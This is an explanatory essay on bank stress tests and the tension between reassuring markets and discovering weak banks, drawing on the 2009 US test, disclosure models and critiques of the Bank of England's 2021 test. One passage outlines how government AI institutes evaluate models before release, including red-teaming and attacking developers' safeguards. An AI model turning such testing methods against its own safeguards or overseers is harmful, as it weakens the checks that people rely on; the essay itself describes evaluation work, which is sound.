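# Reassurance versus discovery as competing aims of government-run safety tests

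## What a stress test is and the two aims it serves

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a specified severe downturn. Capital is, roughly, the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors do. Banks began running these tests on themselves in the 1990s, according to *Stress Testing and Macroprudential Regulation* (Anderson, 2016). Since the financial crisis of 2007–2008, bank supervisors, the public officials who oversee banks, have also made them a major tool.

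Suppose that a supervisor runs a stress test and finds that one large bank would not survive a bad recession. The bank still pays its depositors on demand, and nobody outside knows about the problem. The supervisor wanted to discover such weaknesses, since there may still be time to repair the bank. But if the supervisor publishes the finding, depositors and lenders may pull their money out, and the bank may collapse this week instead of in a recession that might never have come. If the supervisor instead keeps quiet, or arranges the test so that the bank barely passes, the public stays calm only because it has been misled. Goodhart (2016), in *In Praise of Stress Tests*, sees this dilemma as a source of distortion in the whole process, because the authorities have to name a bank that fails, and markets then turn against it.

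Governments have recently begun to test AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. This raises the question of whether those testers are also inclined to report good news. Governments have tested banks for longer, and some of the terms used in those tests need explaining.

### Capital, and why banks suffer runs

An invented bank has £1,000 million of assets, made up of £200 million in cash, £400 million in mortgages and £400 million in loans to businesses. It owes £928 million to depositors and other creditors. The remaining £72 million is its capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Shareholders supplied it by buying shares or leaving past profits in the bank. Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not a store of cash. When a borrower defaults on £1 million,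 the bank's assets shrink by £1 million, its debts stay the same, and its capital falls by the same amount as its assets.

Supervisors compare a bank's capital with its assets, weighted for risk. If cash counts for nothing, a mortgage for half its value and a business loan for all of it, the invented bank has risk-weighted assets of 0 + 200 + 400 = £600 million. The highest-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, is called common equity tier 1 (CET1), and the CET1 ratio is that capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. If all of the bank's capital is CET1, its ratio is 72 / 600, or 12%.

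A bank can have a respectable ratio and still be fragile, because it funds loans that last for years with money that can be withdrawn any day. If depositors ask for more than the £200 million in cash, the bank has to sell loans quickly at poor prices. At a discount of 15%, the whole loan book fetches £680 million. Adding the cash gives £880 million to meet debts of £928 million, so the last depositors to withdraw would lose money. Even a depositor who thinks the loans are sound therefore has a reason to withdraw early if others seem likely to. A mass withdrawal of this kind is called a run. Deposit insurance removes much of the motive for small savers, but less of it for companies and other banks with large sums at stake. Bad news about a bank's capital can start a run, and so can a lack of information. In 2008 investors could not tell which banks held the bad mortgages and assumed the worst,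 as Barr (2025) recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), worked at the Treasury when the government ran the first American stress test in 2009.

### The test, step by step

The tester starts by writing a scenario, an imagined recession described in numbers. In its latest test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that US unemployment would rise to 10% and that prices would fall by 30% for houses, 39% for commercial property and 58% for shares. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a five-year scenario, set off by a breakdown in world trade, in which the British economy shrinks by 5% and interest rates reach 8%. Scenarios are meant to be "severe but plausible". The Bank of England's staff begin with the worst 1% of past changes in advanced economies,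 then enlarge the shocks where they think risks have built up. Anderson calls the lack of a settled standard for severity a widely recognised drawback of the method, but also notes that it leaves testers free to explore dangers absent from recent history.

The next step is to run loss models, which are statistical formulas that estimate the defaults and lost income a recession would cause at a particular bank. The Fed runs its own models on data the banks supply, while the Bank of England considers the banks' estimates alongside its own. For the invented bank, suppose the models give losses of 2% on mortgages (£8 million) and 10% on business loans (£40 million), for a total of £48 million. The bank earns £18 million before those losses over the same period, so its capital falls by £30 million.

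The tester must also decide how the bank behaves during the scenario. A bank under strain can keep its capital ratio up by lending less, which reduces the risk-weighted assets that its capital is divided by, but if every bank does this the recession gets worse. The Bank of England therefore assumes that banks keep lending to creditworthy customers throughout. Under that assumption, the invented bank's risk-weighted assets stay at £600 million and its CET1 ratio falls from 12% to 7%.

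The figure that matters is the lowest capital ratio reached during the test, because a bank that runs out of capital in the second year can't benefit from a recovery in the third. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, the combined capital ratio of 32 large banks fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, after almost $708 billion of losses, and then rose to 12.7%. Individual banks can fare worse than the group. The Fed's *Appendix A* shows Ally Financial, a mid-sized lender, falling from 10.2% to 7.8%. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) projected a fall from 15.8% to 12.1% across the EU's large banks.

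Then the tester compares the low point with a hurdle rate, the capital ratio a bank must stay above in order to pass. With a hurdle of 7.5% the invented bank needs £45 million of capital and has £42 million left. It fails, by £3 million on a balance sheet of a billion. It would not have taken much to pass it:

| What the tester assumes | Capital left | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 ratio | Result at a 7.5% hurdle |
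|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of business loans lost, lending kept up | £42m | £600m | 7.0% | Fail |
| 9% of business loans lost, lending kept up | £46m | £600m | 7.7% | Pass |
| 10% of business loans lost, bank cuts business lending by £50m | £42m | £550m | 7.6% | Pass |

Each of the three rows is defensible, and an outsider who sees only the word "pass" cannot tell which one the tester used. The tester also chooses the hurdle. The American legal minimum for the CET1 ratio is 4.5%. Under the international rules that Goodhart describes, a bank between 4.5% and 7% may stay open but faces limits on payments such as dividends and share buy-backs. The Bank of England used to set hurdle rates above the bare minimum for the largest banks. According to Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST*, it applied a lower standard in 2025, judging the system against minimum requirements of 6.2%. The EBA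 sets no pass mark.

A bank that falls short has to rebuild its capital. Stopping dividends until profits make up the shortfall may be enough. Otherwise, the bank needs recapitalisation, meaning new capital from private investors or the state. Supervisors now also use the results for banks that are in no immediate trouble. Since 2020, the US Federal Reserve has used the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, to set an extra layer of capital that the bank must hold in ordinary times. The Fed suspended this link for 2026 and is keeping the existing requirements until 2027. The Bank of England uses its test as one input to its judgement about each bank and does not set capital requirements automatically from the results.

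In the last step, all three authorities publish detailed results for each bank, along with an overall conclusion. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June that its test had "confirmed" that large banks were well positioned for a severe recession. The EBA called the banks' strong performance reassuring but added that they still needed to maintain adequate capital. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) concluded that banks could keep supporting growth even if conditions turned out materially worse than expected.

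### Reassurance and discovery

Headlines like these serve reassurance, the aim of making outsiders confident in the banks under test. Discovery is the aim of finding weaknesses that the tester did not know about. Barr says the 2009 test had both aims. It was meant to reverse a loss of confidence and to reveal weaknesses that threatened the banks' solvency. A pass reassures people only if they believe the bank could have failed, so a tester who wants to reassure has to make at least some honest effort to find weaknesses. But a tester who aims to reassure may choose differently from one who aims to discover weaknesses at nearly every step above.

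A tester who wants to reassure the public needs a scenario harsh enough for outsiders to take seriously and mild enough for most banks to pass. Goodhart suspects that the authorities do roughly this, setting the shock so that a set of banks chosen in advance fails, "not too many, nor too few". Goodhart admits that this is an outsider's suspicion, and insiders would deny it. A tester who wants to discover weaknesses learns more by running several scenarios, including strange ones, to see where banks break. When Barr was in charge of supervision at the Fed, staff ran extra scenarios of this sort, such as high inflation in a stagnant economy and the failure of large trading partners outside the banking system. They kept the results separate from the banks' capital requirements. But Goodhart points out that officials may not want to imagine a crisis in which their own policies have failed, such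 as a break-up of the eurozone.

Whether to publish the loss models is a harder question, and American regulators and banks have been fighting over it since bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024. Publishing the models would let outsiders check them, which could build trust. It may also be fairer, since a bank would seem to have some claim to see and object to a model that determines how much capital it must by law hold. Barr objects that publishing the models is like handing out exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks were already gaming the test without the full models, by buying short-term financial insurance against a deep recession much like the Fed's scenario. The insurance was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Renewing it in a real downturn would have been prohibitively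 expensive, so it mostly just improved the banks' test results.

That episode is decent evidence that banks will exploit what they know about a test, but it does not show how much worse the problem gets once they know everything. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, complains that the Fed accepted in its own proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. Barr warns of "illusory comfort", meaning that a test that stops discovering things will eventually stop deserving trust. Barr would rather separate the test from capital requirements altogether, which would remove most of the fairness argument for publishing the models and let supervisors change scenarios as they liked.

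The Fed's board, by contrast, voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to invite comment on scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, who wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find vulnerabilities and challenge banks' assumptions.

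Neither aim settles how much detail to publish. Outsiders care about how well the published results separate sound banks from weak ones. Detail can help calm a panic when it clears most banks, but it can worsen the panic when it singles out a weak one. Regulators looking for weaknesses do not strictly need to publish at all. Goodhart thinks they could test more honestly in private if they did not fear leaks. Barr cares as much about discovery but would keep publishing each bank's results, arguing that investors then put pressure on the weak ones. The disagreement seems to depend on whether regulators who test in private would act on their findings without that pressure.

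Tests also differ in how they present their results. A test with a pass mark publicly certifies that whatever passes is safe enough, while a report describes what the tester found. The EBA's exercise is closer to a report, because it publishes tables and sets no pass mark, though a reader of the EBA's summary could easily take it for a certificate.

### What a government AI test consists of

The main government testers of AI are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Their tests of a model before its public release are called pre-deployment evaluations. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of this work, describes several kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do by giving it sets of questions,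 on chemistry or biology for example, or long tasks that require software tools, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help out of the model. Some studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Testers also attack the safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from being misused or causing harm. For capability tests, AISI asks developers for a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task might otherwise seem unable to do it. A quick automated round takes a few days, and a full one takes several weeks.

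AISI's tests do not produce a single figure like a CET1 ratio, and there is no agreed hurdle for the results. AISI wrote that it had begun to identify capability thresholds, which are abilities that would signal severe risk and should trigger some action. It hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. It also doubted that its methods drew out everything a determined user could get a model to do, so a low score might only mean that the test was weak. The institute judged the science "too nascent" for certification and instead offered developers and governments a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

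## How a test calms a bank run, and when hiding weak banks pays

The first American stress test is the usual example of a test that helped to end a panic. In February 2009 supervisors launched the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), which tested all 19 American-owned banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets. Together they held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The government had averted a collapse the previous autumn by putting capital into many banks and widening its guarantees of their debts, but lenders still did not trust the banks. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Bernanke (2009), then the Fed's chairman, attributed this partly to the losses people expected and partly to investors' unusual uncertainty about how large those losses would be.

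Uncertainty like this can do more damage than bad news. For example, a bank with $40 billion of capital might face losses of anywhere from $10 billion to $60 billion. A lender who can withdraw today has little reason to wait and find out, even if the most likely loss is $20 billion. If a supervisor then credibly announces that losses would reach $35 billion in a severe recession, the lender can relax, even though that figure is higher than $20 billion, because the bank would survive the loss.

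### Bad news that investors believed

The SCAP's harsher scenario had unemployment averaging 10.3% in 2010 and house prices falling by 22% in 2009 and a further 7% the next year (Ross, Rhee and Metrick, *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*). The results came out on 7 May. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the 19 firms' losses in that scenario at $599.2 billion over two years. The firms would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than American commercial banks had seen in any two years since 1920, including during the Great Depression.

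Judged on their position at the end of 2008, ten of the firms needed another $185 billion to come through the scenario with enough capital. By May they had covered about $110 billion of that, which left $74.6 billion to raise. Bank of America had to find $33.9 billion and PNC only $0.6 billion. Citigroup had started with the largest gap, $92.6 billion, and had closed all but $5.5 billion of it, partly through a plan to swap preferred shares for ordinary ones. Preferred shares pay a set dividend and take losses only after ordinary shares do. Such a swap brings in no new money, but it increases the amount of capital that takes losses first. By the Fed's account, the firms had almost enough capital in total, but too little of it was in ordinary shares.

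Investors had several reasons to believe these figures. Supervisors named the ten firms and published each firm's estimated losses by type of loan, so analysts could compare these estimates with their own. In *The supervisory capital assessment program*, Bernanke (2010) thought this detail was an important reason for the test's success, although some observers had warned beforehand that publishing might backfire. The Fed's loss rates were also near the middle of outside estimates. More than half of the firms failed, so the test did not look much like a whitewash.

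The figures were less independent than they may have looked, though this does not seem to have bothered investors much. More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on them for ten weeks, but they had to start from the banks' own estimates, as Bernanke (2013) later acknowledged in *Stress Testing Banks*. Ross and colleagues also cite a Wall Street Journal report, published two days after the results, that banks had won concessions and that the Fed had cut billions from some of its first shortfall estimates.

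A believable estimate that Bank of America needed $33.9 billion more capital could still have started a run on the bank. Each firm had six months to raise the money from private investors, and the Treasury had promised to supply the rest. That promise was probably the main reason there was no run, because creditors knew both how much was missing and who would provide it. No firm applied to the Treasury's programme, which closed that November. Nine of the ten raised their capital privately. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC (now Ally Financial), took public money from a separate rescue of the car industry. Within a year the 19 firms had added more than $200 billion of common equity, though Bernanke admitted in May 2010 that bank lending was still shrinking.

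It is hard to tell how much of the calm came from the results and how much from the promise. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied how each bank's share price moved around the announcements and found that investors had largely worked out which banks had gaps but not how big the gaps were. After adjusting for what investors already expected, the shares of banks with larger gaps did worse, so investors did learn something new from the results.

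But the researchers had no direct measure of what investors expected. According to Liberty Street Economics (2011), a New York Fed blog, they inferred it from share prices on an earlier date, when officials set out the terms of the Treasury's capital and said the test would not lead to banks being nationalised. Prices moved on that news too, which suggests that the promise had an effect of its own. The blog concludes that the test quelled the panic by supplying information, but it acknowledges that this assumes the panic was about a lack of information. Some creditors were counting on government support. Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, said it would have rated Citigroup four notches lower without that support, according to Ross and colleagues.

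### When true information does harm

The American government could afford to back its banks, but a government that can't may do better to disclose less about them. Andy Haldane, who ran the Bank of England's financial stability work during the crisis, later said that full openness at the time would have been "shouting 'fire' in the theatre" (quoted in Parlasca, 2021, *Time Inconsistency in Stress Test Design*). Haelim Anderson (2020) provides some evidence for this view in *The Value of Opacity in a Banking Crisis*, which reports that suppressing information about banks' balance sheets in a crisis had a significant positive effect on deposits.

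Economists also have a more general argument that accurate information can do harm, called the Hirshleifer effect after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. Suppose two banks know that one of them will lose £40 million next year, with even odds on which. Either could survive a loss of £20 million but not one of £40 million, so if they agree now to split the loss, both survive. If a regulator first finds out which bank will be hit and announces it, the other bank has no reason to sign the agreement, and the unlucky one fails. The announcement prevents the banks from insuring each other and doesn't help anyone avoid the loss. Real banks share risks by lending to each other and trading contracts that pay out when things go wrong, and Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, put damage to these arrangements first among the harms of publishing test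 results.

A regulator can calm creditors by staying silent about which banks are weak only while creditors are fairly confident. They then lend to every bank on terms that reflect the average one. Once they think the average bank is in trouble, they withdraw from all of them, and the regulator has to release some information to keep them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), worked out how much a sender (here the regulator) can influence a receiver (here a creditor) without lying. The sender designs a test, announces exactly how it works and commits to reporting the outcome. The receiver knows the design, updates beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability and then acts. The sender cannot make the receiver too optimistic on average. But the receiver's decision often depends on a threshold. If a creditor needs to be only 80% sure of a bank, a result that leaves the creditor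 99% sure is more convincing than necessary. The sender therefore does best with a test whose good result leaves the receiver just confident enough to act as the sender wants.

### A hundred banks

Suppose that 60 of 100 banks are sound and 40 are weak. Creditors know these numbers but not which banks are sound, and they keep their money in a bank only if they think it is at least 80% likely to be sound. With no test, every bank looks 60% likely to be sound, so creditors run on all 100.

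A regulator now tests the banks and learns which are weak. Full disclosure would mean passing the 60 sound banks and failing the other 40. But the regulator can also pass some weak banks on purpose, which is partial disclosure. Creditors who know this will still stay if at least 80% of the banks that pass are sound. The most lenient test that still prevents a run therefore passes 75 banks, 60 sound and 15 weak. Passing a sixteenth weak bank would lower the sound share to 60/76, or about 79%, and creditors would run on every bank that passed.

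Whether the leniency is worthwhile depends on what happens to weak banks. Suppose a run on a bank costs 10 units. A weak bank hidden among the sound ones escapes a run but has a 50% chance of failing later, which also costs 10. With no test, the total cost is 1,000. Partial disclosure, which hides 15 weak banks, brings 25 runs, costing 250, and an expected 7.5 later failures, costing 75, for a total of 325. Full disclosure brings 40 runs and costs 400, so hiding the 15 banks is the better policy.

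Now suppose that the state can recapitalise each failed bank for 3, which makes it sound and prevents the run:

| What the regulator publishes | Passes | Fails | Cost if creditors run on failed banks | Cost if the state recapitalises failed banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure | 60 sound, 15 weak | 25 weak | 250 + 75 = 325 | 75 + 75 = 150 |
| Full disclosure | 60 sound | 40 weak | 400 | 120 |

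The ranking reverses. Hiding any one of the 15 banks that the regulator could hide costs 5 on average, because the bank fails half the time. Exposing it costs 10 if a run follows, but only 3 if the state recapitalises it. Exposure is therefore better whenever recapitalising a bank costs less than 5. The state could also skip the test and recapitalise all 100 banks, but at 3 each that would cost 300, so knowing which 40 need the money is worth a good deal.

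*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2015) studies the same link between disclosure and public money in a full economic model. Disclosure helps investors tell good banks from bad ones, but it can also start runs. A government with healthy finances can reveal more because it can deal with the runs, and it may even end up spending less than a poorer one. The 2009 test fits this well, since supervisors published a great deal and the Treasury's programme spent nothing, but it is only one case.

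### What Goldstein and Leitner prove

In the example all weak banks are alike and the costs are invented. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, work out more generally when a regulator should publish all, some or none of its test results. Each bank in their model owns an asset that will pay an uncertain amount. The regulator can forecast part of this amount, called the bank's type. The rest is an unpredictable shock that averages zero. A bank earns an extra return only if it ends up with at least 1 in cash. This threshold could also represent the point at which creditors run.

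A bank can guarantee that it reaches 1 by selling its asset before the shock, as long as buyers will pay at least 1. Buyers pay what the asset is worth on average, given what the regulator has told them. The sale therefore insures the bank against the shock, and a weak bank loses this insurance if the regulator reveals its type, as in Hirshleifer's argument. Goldstein and Leitner assume that the regulator chooses a grading rule before seeing any bank's type and then sticks to it.

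In the model's first case, banks do not know their own type. If the average type is 1 or more, the regulator does not need to publish anything, because buyers will pay at least 1 for any bank's asset and every bank gets its insurance. Full disclosure does equally well only if even the weakest type is worth 1 or more. If the average is below 1, publishing nothing leaves every bank uninsured, while full disclosure insures only the strong ones. The best result then requires partial disclosure, in which the regulator gives a high grade to every bank worth 1 or more and to as many weaker banks as it can add before the group's average drops below 1.

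For instance, if half the banks are worth 1.1 and half are worth 0.7, the average is 0.9, so without a test nobody can sell for 1. Each strong bank has 0.1 to spare and each weak one is 0.3 short, so three strong banks offset one weak bank and bring the average to 1. The regulator therefore passes all the strong banks and a third of the weak ones.

When some weak banks are weaker than others, the regulator also has to decide which to pass. Write θ for a bank's type and ε for the shock. Passing a weak bank uses up 1 − θ of what the strong banks have to spare. The benefit is the chance that the bank would otherwise have ended up below 1. The regulator should pass weak banks in order of the ratio of benefit to cost, until nothing is left to spare:

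G(θ) = Pr(ε < 1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

If the shocks follow a bell curve, this ratio is highest for the banks closest to 1, so the best test has an ordinary pass mark set somewhat below 1. With some other distributions, the order reverses. Suppose a bank worth 0.9 would miss the threshold 10% of the time, and a bank worth 0.7 would miss it 90% of the time. The ratios are 0.1/0.1 = 1 and 0.9/0.3 = 3, so a pass does more good at the weaker bank. The best test would then fail a middling bank and pass a worse one, which a supervisor would probably find hard to defend in public.

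If banks know their own condition, a very strong bank will not sell at a price lowered by weak ones unless it values the insurance enough to accept the loss. To persuade it to sell, the regulator has to group it with stronger banks, and may need several grades instead of two. Some disclosure can therefore be necessary even when the average bank is above the threshold. Goldstein and Leitner then add two practical restrictions. The regulator may not assign grades by lottery, and stronger banks must not end up worse off than weaker ones. Under these restrictions, the best test usually has two cut-offs, and under some conditions only full disclosure is best. Hiding weak banks is therefore not always best in their model, even though nobody in it can repair a bank.

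They also consider a regulator who has money to inject. Sometimes it is best to give money to strong banks as well as weak ones, so that the market cannot tell them apart. In 2009, supervisors instead published each firm's capital shortfall, along with a promise of capital. Goldstein and Leitner suspect that supervisors published the shortfalls mainly to convince investors that the promise was credible, which is another reason not to credit the calm to the test results alone.

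### What the example leaves out

The regulator in the 100-bank example makes no mistakes, but a real one does, and the most lenient test leaves no room for error. If the regulator passes 15 weak banks deliberately and one more by accident, the share of passing banks that are sound falls below 80%, and creditors who realise this will run on all of them. A cautious regulator would hide fewer than 15 and so save less.

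The example also treats each run as a separate event. In practice, a run forces a bank to sell assets cheaply, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks and may set off further runs. Exposing 40 banks at once could then cost much more than 400. This strengthens the case for hiding some of them when no public money is available.

A regulator might also privately make the hidden banks rebuild their capital. If it could do this for all 15 at a cost of 3 each, partial disclosure would cost 295 instead of 325 where creditors run on failed banks. Where the state recapitalises failed banks, partial disclosure would cost 120, the same as full disclosure. But the regulator would have to act without pressure from investors, as with the private testing that Goodhart discusses.

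The biggest omission is probably that the number of weak banks is fixed at 40. A bank that expects the regulator to hide its weakness has less reason to be careful, and the effect need not be large to overturn the result. If the certainty of exposure led just eight of the 40 weak banks to become sound, full disclosure would cost 320 even without recapitalisation, slightly less than the 325 for partial disclosure with all 40 still weak. But Goldstein and Sapra warn that publishing detailed results may lead managers to make short-sighted decisions in order to pass. They also point out that traders with access to official results have less reason to investigate banks themselves, so supervisors learn less from market prices. On balance they favour publication because it makes the system more stable, but they worry about too much detail on individual banks.

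Finally, the example leaves out how a bank that passes and then fails makes the next pass harder to believe, as European supervisors discovered after their early tests.

### Why creditors may not believe a pass

So far the regulator in the example has kept its word and failed 25 banks. Once it has seen the results, though, it has a reason to break its word. If creditors trust the announced rule, failing a weak bank costs 10 and passing it costs only 5, so the regulator could cut the total cost from 325 to 200 by passing all 100 banks.

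Creditors can do this calculation too. If they expect the regulator to pass everyone, they learn nothing from a pass. Each bank is still only 60% likely to be sound, so they run on all 100 and the cost is 1,000, as if there had been no test. Everyone would be better off if the regulator could commit in advance to failing 25 banks, but a promise alone does not bind it. Economists call this a commitment problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid it by assuming that commitment is possible, and so do Goldstein and Leitner in their main results.

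Recapitalisation also helps. If the state can repair a bank that fails the test for 3, failing a weak bank costs less than passing it, and the regulator is no longer tempted to hide it. The Treasury's promise in 2009 protected the ten firms that fell short, and it may also have given creditors a reason to believe the results of the other nine, since supervisors had less to fear from failing them. But this works only if officials take later collapses seriously. An official who expects to have left by the time a hidden weak bank collapses might count the expected cost as 2 instead of 5, and would then prefer to pass the bank.

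In Parlasca's model, the central bank cannot lie about who passed, but it can make the test easier. Two banks first decide how prudent to be. The central bank then learns how healthy each of them is, chooses how severe a test to run, and truthfully reports who passes. Before the banks decide, it wants to look tough so that they will be careful. Once their health is settled, it would rather reassure the markets. Banks and investors both anticipate this, so banks take less care and investors treat the choice of an easy test as information.

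Suppose that each bank's health is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a bank passes if its health is at least as high as the severity of the test. The central bank wants investors' average valuation of the two banks to be as high as possible. If their health is 0.6 and 0.4, it sets the severity at 0.4 and both pass. Investors know that it would have chosen a harder test if one bank had been much stronger than the other, so they conclude that neither is far above 0.4. They value both at 0.5, which is less than the better bank deserves. If the banks' health is instead 0.9 and 0.3, the central bank sets the severity at 0.9 and lets the weaker one fail, because investors will then value the stronger one at 0.9. The central bank chooses the harder test when one bank is more than twice as healthy as the other.

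Parlasca proposes that a legislature set the form of the test in advance, even though it cannot set the severity each year. Publishing everything gives banks the strongest reason to be prudent but reassures creditors the least, while publishing nothing does the opposite. Judging all banks against one common hurdle achieves some of both aims, and is the best choice under a wide range of conditions. The legislature can also choose how soft a central bank it wants. A soft central bank runs mild tests in many circumstances, so investors infer less from its mild tests than from those of a strict central bank, and its tests reassure them more. If banks give up little by being prudent, a soft central bank can provide this reassurance and still keep banks careful, but if they give up a lot, a tougher central bank is better.

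Regulators may also care about their reputations. *Information Management in Banking Crises* (Shapiro and Skeie, 2015) describes a regulator with two audiences. Depositors may run if they think the regulator will not put capital into a bad bank, and banks may gamble if they think it will. Neither audience knows how costly it is for the regulator to supply capital. A regulator that can do so cheaply may leave a bad bank alone to look tough, while one that finds it expensive may rescue a bad bank to prevent a run elsewhere. Creditors' uncertainty about this cost complicates recapitalisation. In 2009 the Treasury reduced that uncertainty by publishing its terms for supplying capital before the test results came out.

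In the Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, the economist Pierre Chaigneau describes a dilemma for regulators. Ideally, they would withhold details about individual banks in good times, when creditors trust banks on the whole, and release them in bad times. But creditors who understand this policy will take a release as a sign that times are bad, which tempts the regulator to withhold the details just when they are needed.

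How much a supervisor can distort test results depends on how far creditors trust it. *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* models a supervisor who can misreport the results, and who is more credible when it has more to lose by doing so. A credible supervisor can sometimes prevent failures by publishing a flattering figure for the banking system as a whole. A supervisor with little credibility cannot stop a general run this way, so it has to publish results for each bank, truthful or not, and accept runs on some of them.

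## How stress tests come to favour reassuring results

The regulators in these models know when they are making a weak bank look healthier than it is. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official who now directs Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, thinks that tests can become too reassuring without anyone intending it. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), he denies that officials rig the results or pick scenarios to avoid bad news. Goodhart is more suspicious of them. If Aikman is right, more scrupulous officials would not help much, because the bias comes from how they build the test and what they stand to lose from a bad result.

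### Where the bias comes from

These tests simulate harsh recessions but assume that the financial system stays calm. Testers usually assume that no large foreign bank collapses in disorder, that lenders outside the banking system keep working, and that banks can still borrow, though at a higher price. Aikman objects that such breakdowns did much of the damage in past crises. Testers also tell banks in advance when the recession will end, whereas a bank three months into a real crisis doesn't know whether the worst is over. And they assume that banks will let their capital absorb losses as intended while cutting dividends and bonuses. Central banks stepped in to restrict payouts during the pandemic, which suggests they didn't fully trust banks to do this.

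The banks' own models are another source of optimism. Banks mostly estimate them from mild years, or from recessions that governments softened with public money, so the models are least reliable in an extreme recession. American figures give this worry some support. *US banks lowball loan pain, overstate trading hit in Fed tests* reports that, in one round of tests, the eight US banks classed as systemically important, meaning that their failure could damage the whole financial system, projected loan losses 18% below the Fed's estimates but larger trading losses than the Fed did. GlobalCapital's *Banks' Internal Stress Tests More Optimistic Than Fed's* reports a New York Fed analysis that found banks' own tests more optimistic overall. Neither comparison shows whose figures were right, since the Fed's are estimates too. In Britain, the central bank's staff adjust the banks' projections before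 publishing them, which should remove some of the optimism.

Aikman's other explanations concern the people who run the tests. The authority that tests the banks usually also supervises them, so finding widespread weakness would show that it had let the weakness build up. In Parlasca's model, which Aikman cites, a central bank has a similar motive to choose an easy test. Senior officials also move between central banks, international institutions and eventually the banks themselves, and few would gain from overseeing a test that upset the markets. This is plausible, but Aikman offers no direct evidence that it has changed a result.

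Authorities publish each result as a single figure, with little information about the model behind it or how wrong it could be. Aikman also thinks the Bank of England's language has become more triumphant. In 2016 it reported capital inadequacies at three banks before adding that the system as a whole was sound. By 2021 it was presenting the results as support for a judgement it had already made.

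### From severity to capital loss

Aikman puts the technical part of the complaint in a short formula:

Δk = f(S)

Aikman claims that the models and assumptions used to translate a scenario's severity into a loss of capital are not credible for extreme scenarios. Testers keep making the recession worse, but the estimated loss hardly grows.

The hypothetical bank described earlier shows why one might expect the opposite. It had £72 million of capital, lost £48 million on its loans and earned £18 million, so its capital fell by £30 million. If a recession twice as bad doubles the loan losses to £96 million, capital falls by £78 million even if income stays the same, and the bank is insolvent. The fall in capital more than doubles because the same income covers a smaller share of the loan losses.

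Now suppose that, in the original recession, depositors withdraw £285 million. The bank pays out its £200 million of cash and raises the rest by selling £100 million of business loans at a 15% discount. The sale costs it another £15 million, leaving £27 million of capital against £500 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 5.4% instead of 7%. Withdrawals and forced sales are more likely in a worse recession, so capital losses should accelerate as severity rises. A tester who leaves them out will make the largest errors in the most severe scenarios.

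### The Bank of England's 2021 test

Aikman's main example is the stress test the Bank of England ran during the pandemic. Aikman calculates that world economic growth in the first year of the scenario was about seven standard deviations below its historical average. The world economy had suffered a shock of roughly this size in 2020, and growth doesn't follow a bell curve, under which such a fall would essentially never happen. The figure therefore mainly shows how little past data there was to guide the models.

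The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 15.9% to 10.5%, and all eight stayed above their pass marks. The Bank of England called these marks "reference rates" because it did not plan to use the results to set capital requirements, but it calculated them the same way as its 2019 hurdle rates. Aikman finds the outcome hard to believe. When the real shock came in 2020, investors rushed to sell assets for cash, and important markets seized up until central banks intervened on a huge scale.

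The Bank's own report bears out part of this criticism. Its scenario assumed that investors expected markets to keep functioning, so British share prices fell by only 20%, and the Bank left out the separate set of trading shocks that it normally includes. Trading operations ended up adding slightly to the banks' capital. The comparison with the Bank's previous full test, in 2019, is also odd at first sight:

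| | 2019 test | 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in UK GDP | 4.7% | 9% |
| Peak UK unemployment | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| Bank of England interest rate | Rises to 4% | Falls below zero |
| Loan losses over five years | £150.7 billion | £91.5 billion |
| Effect of trading on the CET1 ratio | −1.5 points | +0.2 points |
| Fall in the CET1 ratio | 5.2 points | 5.5 points |

The British economy shrank almost twice as much, but the banks lost far less on their loans. The Bank attributes the smaller losses to low interest rates, which made debts cheaper to service, and to a quick recovery in output and house prices. Those are good reasons, and they expose a weakness in Aikman's formula, which reduces severity to a single number even though a very deep recession can still be fairly mild for borrowers. But they also mean that "seven standard deviations" makes the test sound harder than it was, as does the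 Bank's description of the scenario as extremely severe.

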